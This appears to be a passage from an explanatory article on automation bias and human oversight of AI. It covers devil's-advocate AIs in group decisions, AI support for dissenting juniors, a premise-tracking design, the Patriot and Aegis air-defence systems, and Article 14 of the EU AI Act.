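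A more persuasive devil's advocate would also lead groups to reject more correct predictions. If the AI is right nine times in ten, an opponent who always argues against it will argue for the wrong answer nine times in ten. In this experiment, groups did not significantly reduce their use of correct predictions. But members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lower than members of some other groups rated theirs, and they found their teammates' information less useful. An organisation that asked its staff whether they liked the procedure might drop it even if it worked.

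### Support for a dissenting member

A group may already have a member who doubts the machine but is afraid to say so. The Korean experiment with three senior members and one junior tested two ways for an AI to help. It either raised its own objections or also passed on the junior's objections as if they were its own. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report how this felt to the juniors, on seven-point scales:

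| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI raises its own objections | AI also passes on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors felt less safe with the private channel, which was meant to protect them. Some had expected their opinion to carry more weight coming from the AI, but the seniors ignored it. They also had to follow the discussion while writing to the AI and waiting for it to post. When the AI raised only its own objections, juniors felt they were not alone in disagreeing.

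Each version had only 12 juniors, and the tasks, such as choosing a team leader, had no correct answer. The study therefore can't show whether either version improves decisions or makes groups less likely to follow a machine. The groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 percent of the time. Asking junior members first and openly may work better than hiding who spoke for getting them to point out a machine's errors, but the experiment did not test that.

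### Putting the premises on record

A devil's advocate attacks a conclusion, but team members may agree on the conclusion and still disagree about the reasons for it. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes that an AI should keep a list of the premises behind each recommendation, with each premise marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. The software blocks the decision until the team has committed to every premise it depends on. An expert can override the block, in which case the system records the risk.

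For the agent that recommends closing Ana and Ben's shop, the list might look like this:

| Premise | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The aim is to cut costs this year | Goal | Contested: Ben wants to keep a branch in the town |
| Sales fell because fewer people want the products | Belief about causes | Contested: Ben knows about the roadworks |
| Six months of sales figures are enough to decide | Standard of evidence | Draft |

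The type determines what to do next. Ana and Ben have to discuss the goal, investigate the cause of the fall in sales, and agree on how much evidence they need. To save time, the AI would show them only the premises that could change the decision, and a test for each. For example, they could compare the shop's sales with those of another shop whose street stayed open.

Of the remedies here, only this one directly addresses agreement that hides different problems, because Ana and Ben could not approve the closure without noticing that they want different things. It also leaves good advice intact if the premises behind the advice hold up. But Jain reports no experiment, only a design and some predictions, such as fewer mistaken acceptances and rejections. The list of premises can also omit the one that matters. If the agent writes the list and lacks the information that streets can close, it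 may leave out "customers can reach the shop". Team members should therefore add their own premises before they see the agent's. And if the software blocks too many decisions, people may start committing to premises without reading them, much as users of agents tire of approving requests.

### How the US Army and Navy ran similar machines

An organisation's training and default settings affect every decision its staff make with a machine. CSET compares two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both can track aircraft and missiles, identify threats and fire without human input, but can also let people make these decisions.

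The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Crews had the authority to stop the system, but critics said their training relied on rote drills and gave them little practice in using their judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews further reason to trust it. In 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three allied aircrew. In some of these incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the mistaken target.

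The Navy relied more on people than on automation. Several qualified sailors work on identifying an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But in 1988 the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode Aegis, reporting that an Iranian airliner was descending when the system correctly showed it climbing, and nearly 300 people died.

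CSET concludes that organisations can shape automation bias through their policies, but that neither of the two approaches it compares removes the risk. The comparison cannot show which approach is safer because it rests on a few incidents 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats. CSET also does not report how many attacks either system stopped or how many mistakes crews prevented.

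The Navy's manual also shows that distrust of a machine does not by itself make people cautious. It required crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft did not give the correct identification signal. An organisation has to decide what people should do when they doubt the machine and cannot check it, because doubting it can be as dangerous as trusting it if the default is to fire.

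### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that Article 14 requires providers (the companies that supply these systems) to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Article 14 specifically mentions systems that give information or recommendations to people who make decisions. Overseers must also be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

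The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied these rules from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028. A company therefore has to check the amended timetable rather than rely on the 2024 text.

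Awareness of the bias is a modest goal, since the crews trained about it still missed what the machine didn't flag. A provider could also meet the requirement with a paragraph in a manual, but the employer using the system sets the workload, which can leave nobody time to check.

Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate checks are sensible because neither person can simply defer to the other. But both know that the system has proposed a match, so they can still make the same mistake. An organisation could test how carefully they look by occasionally giving them pairs of faces that it knows do not match.
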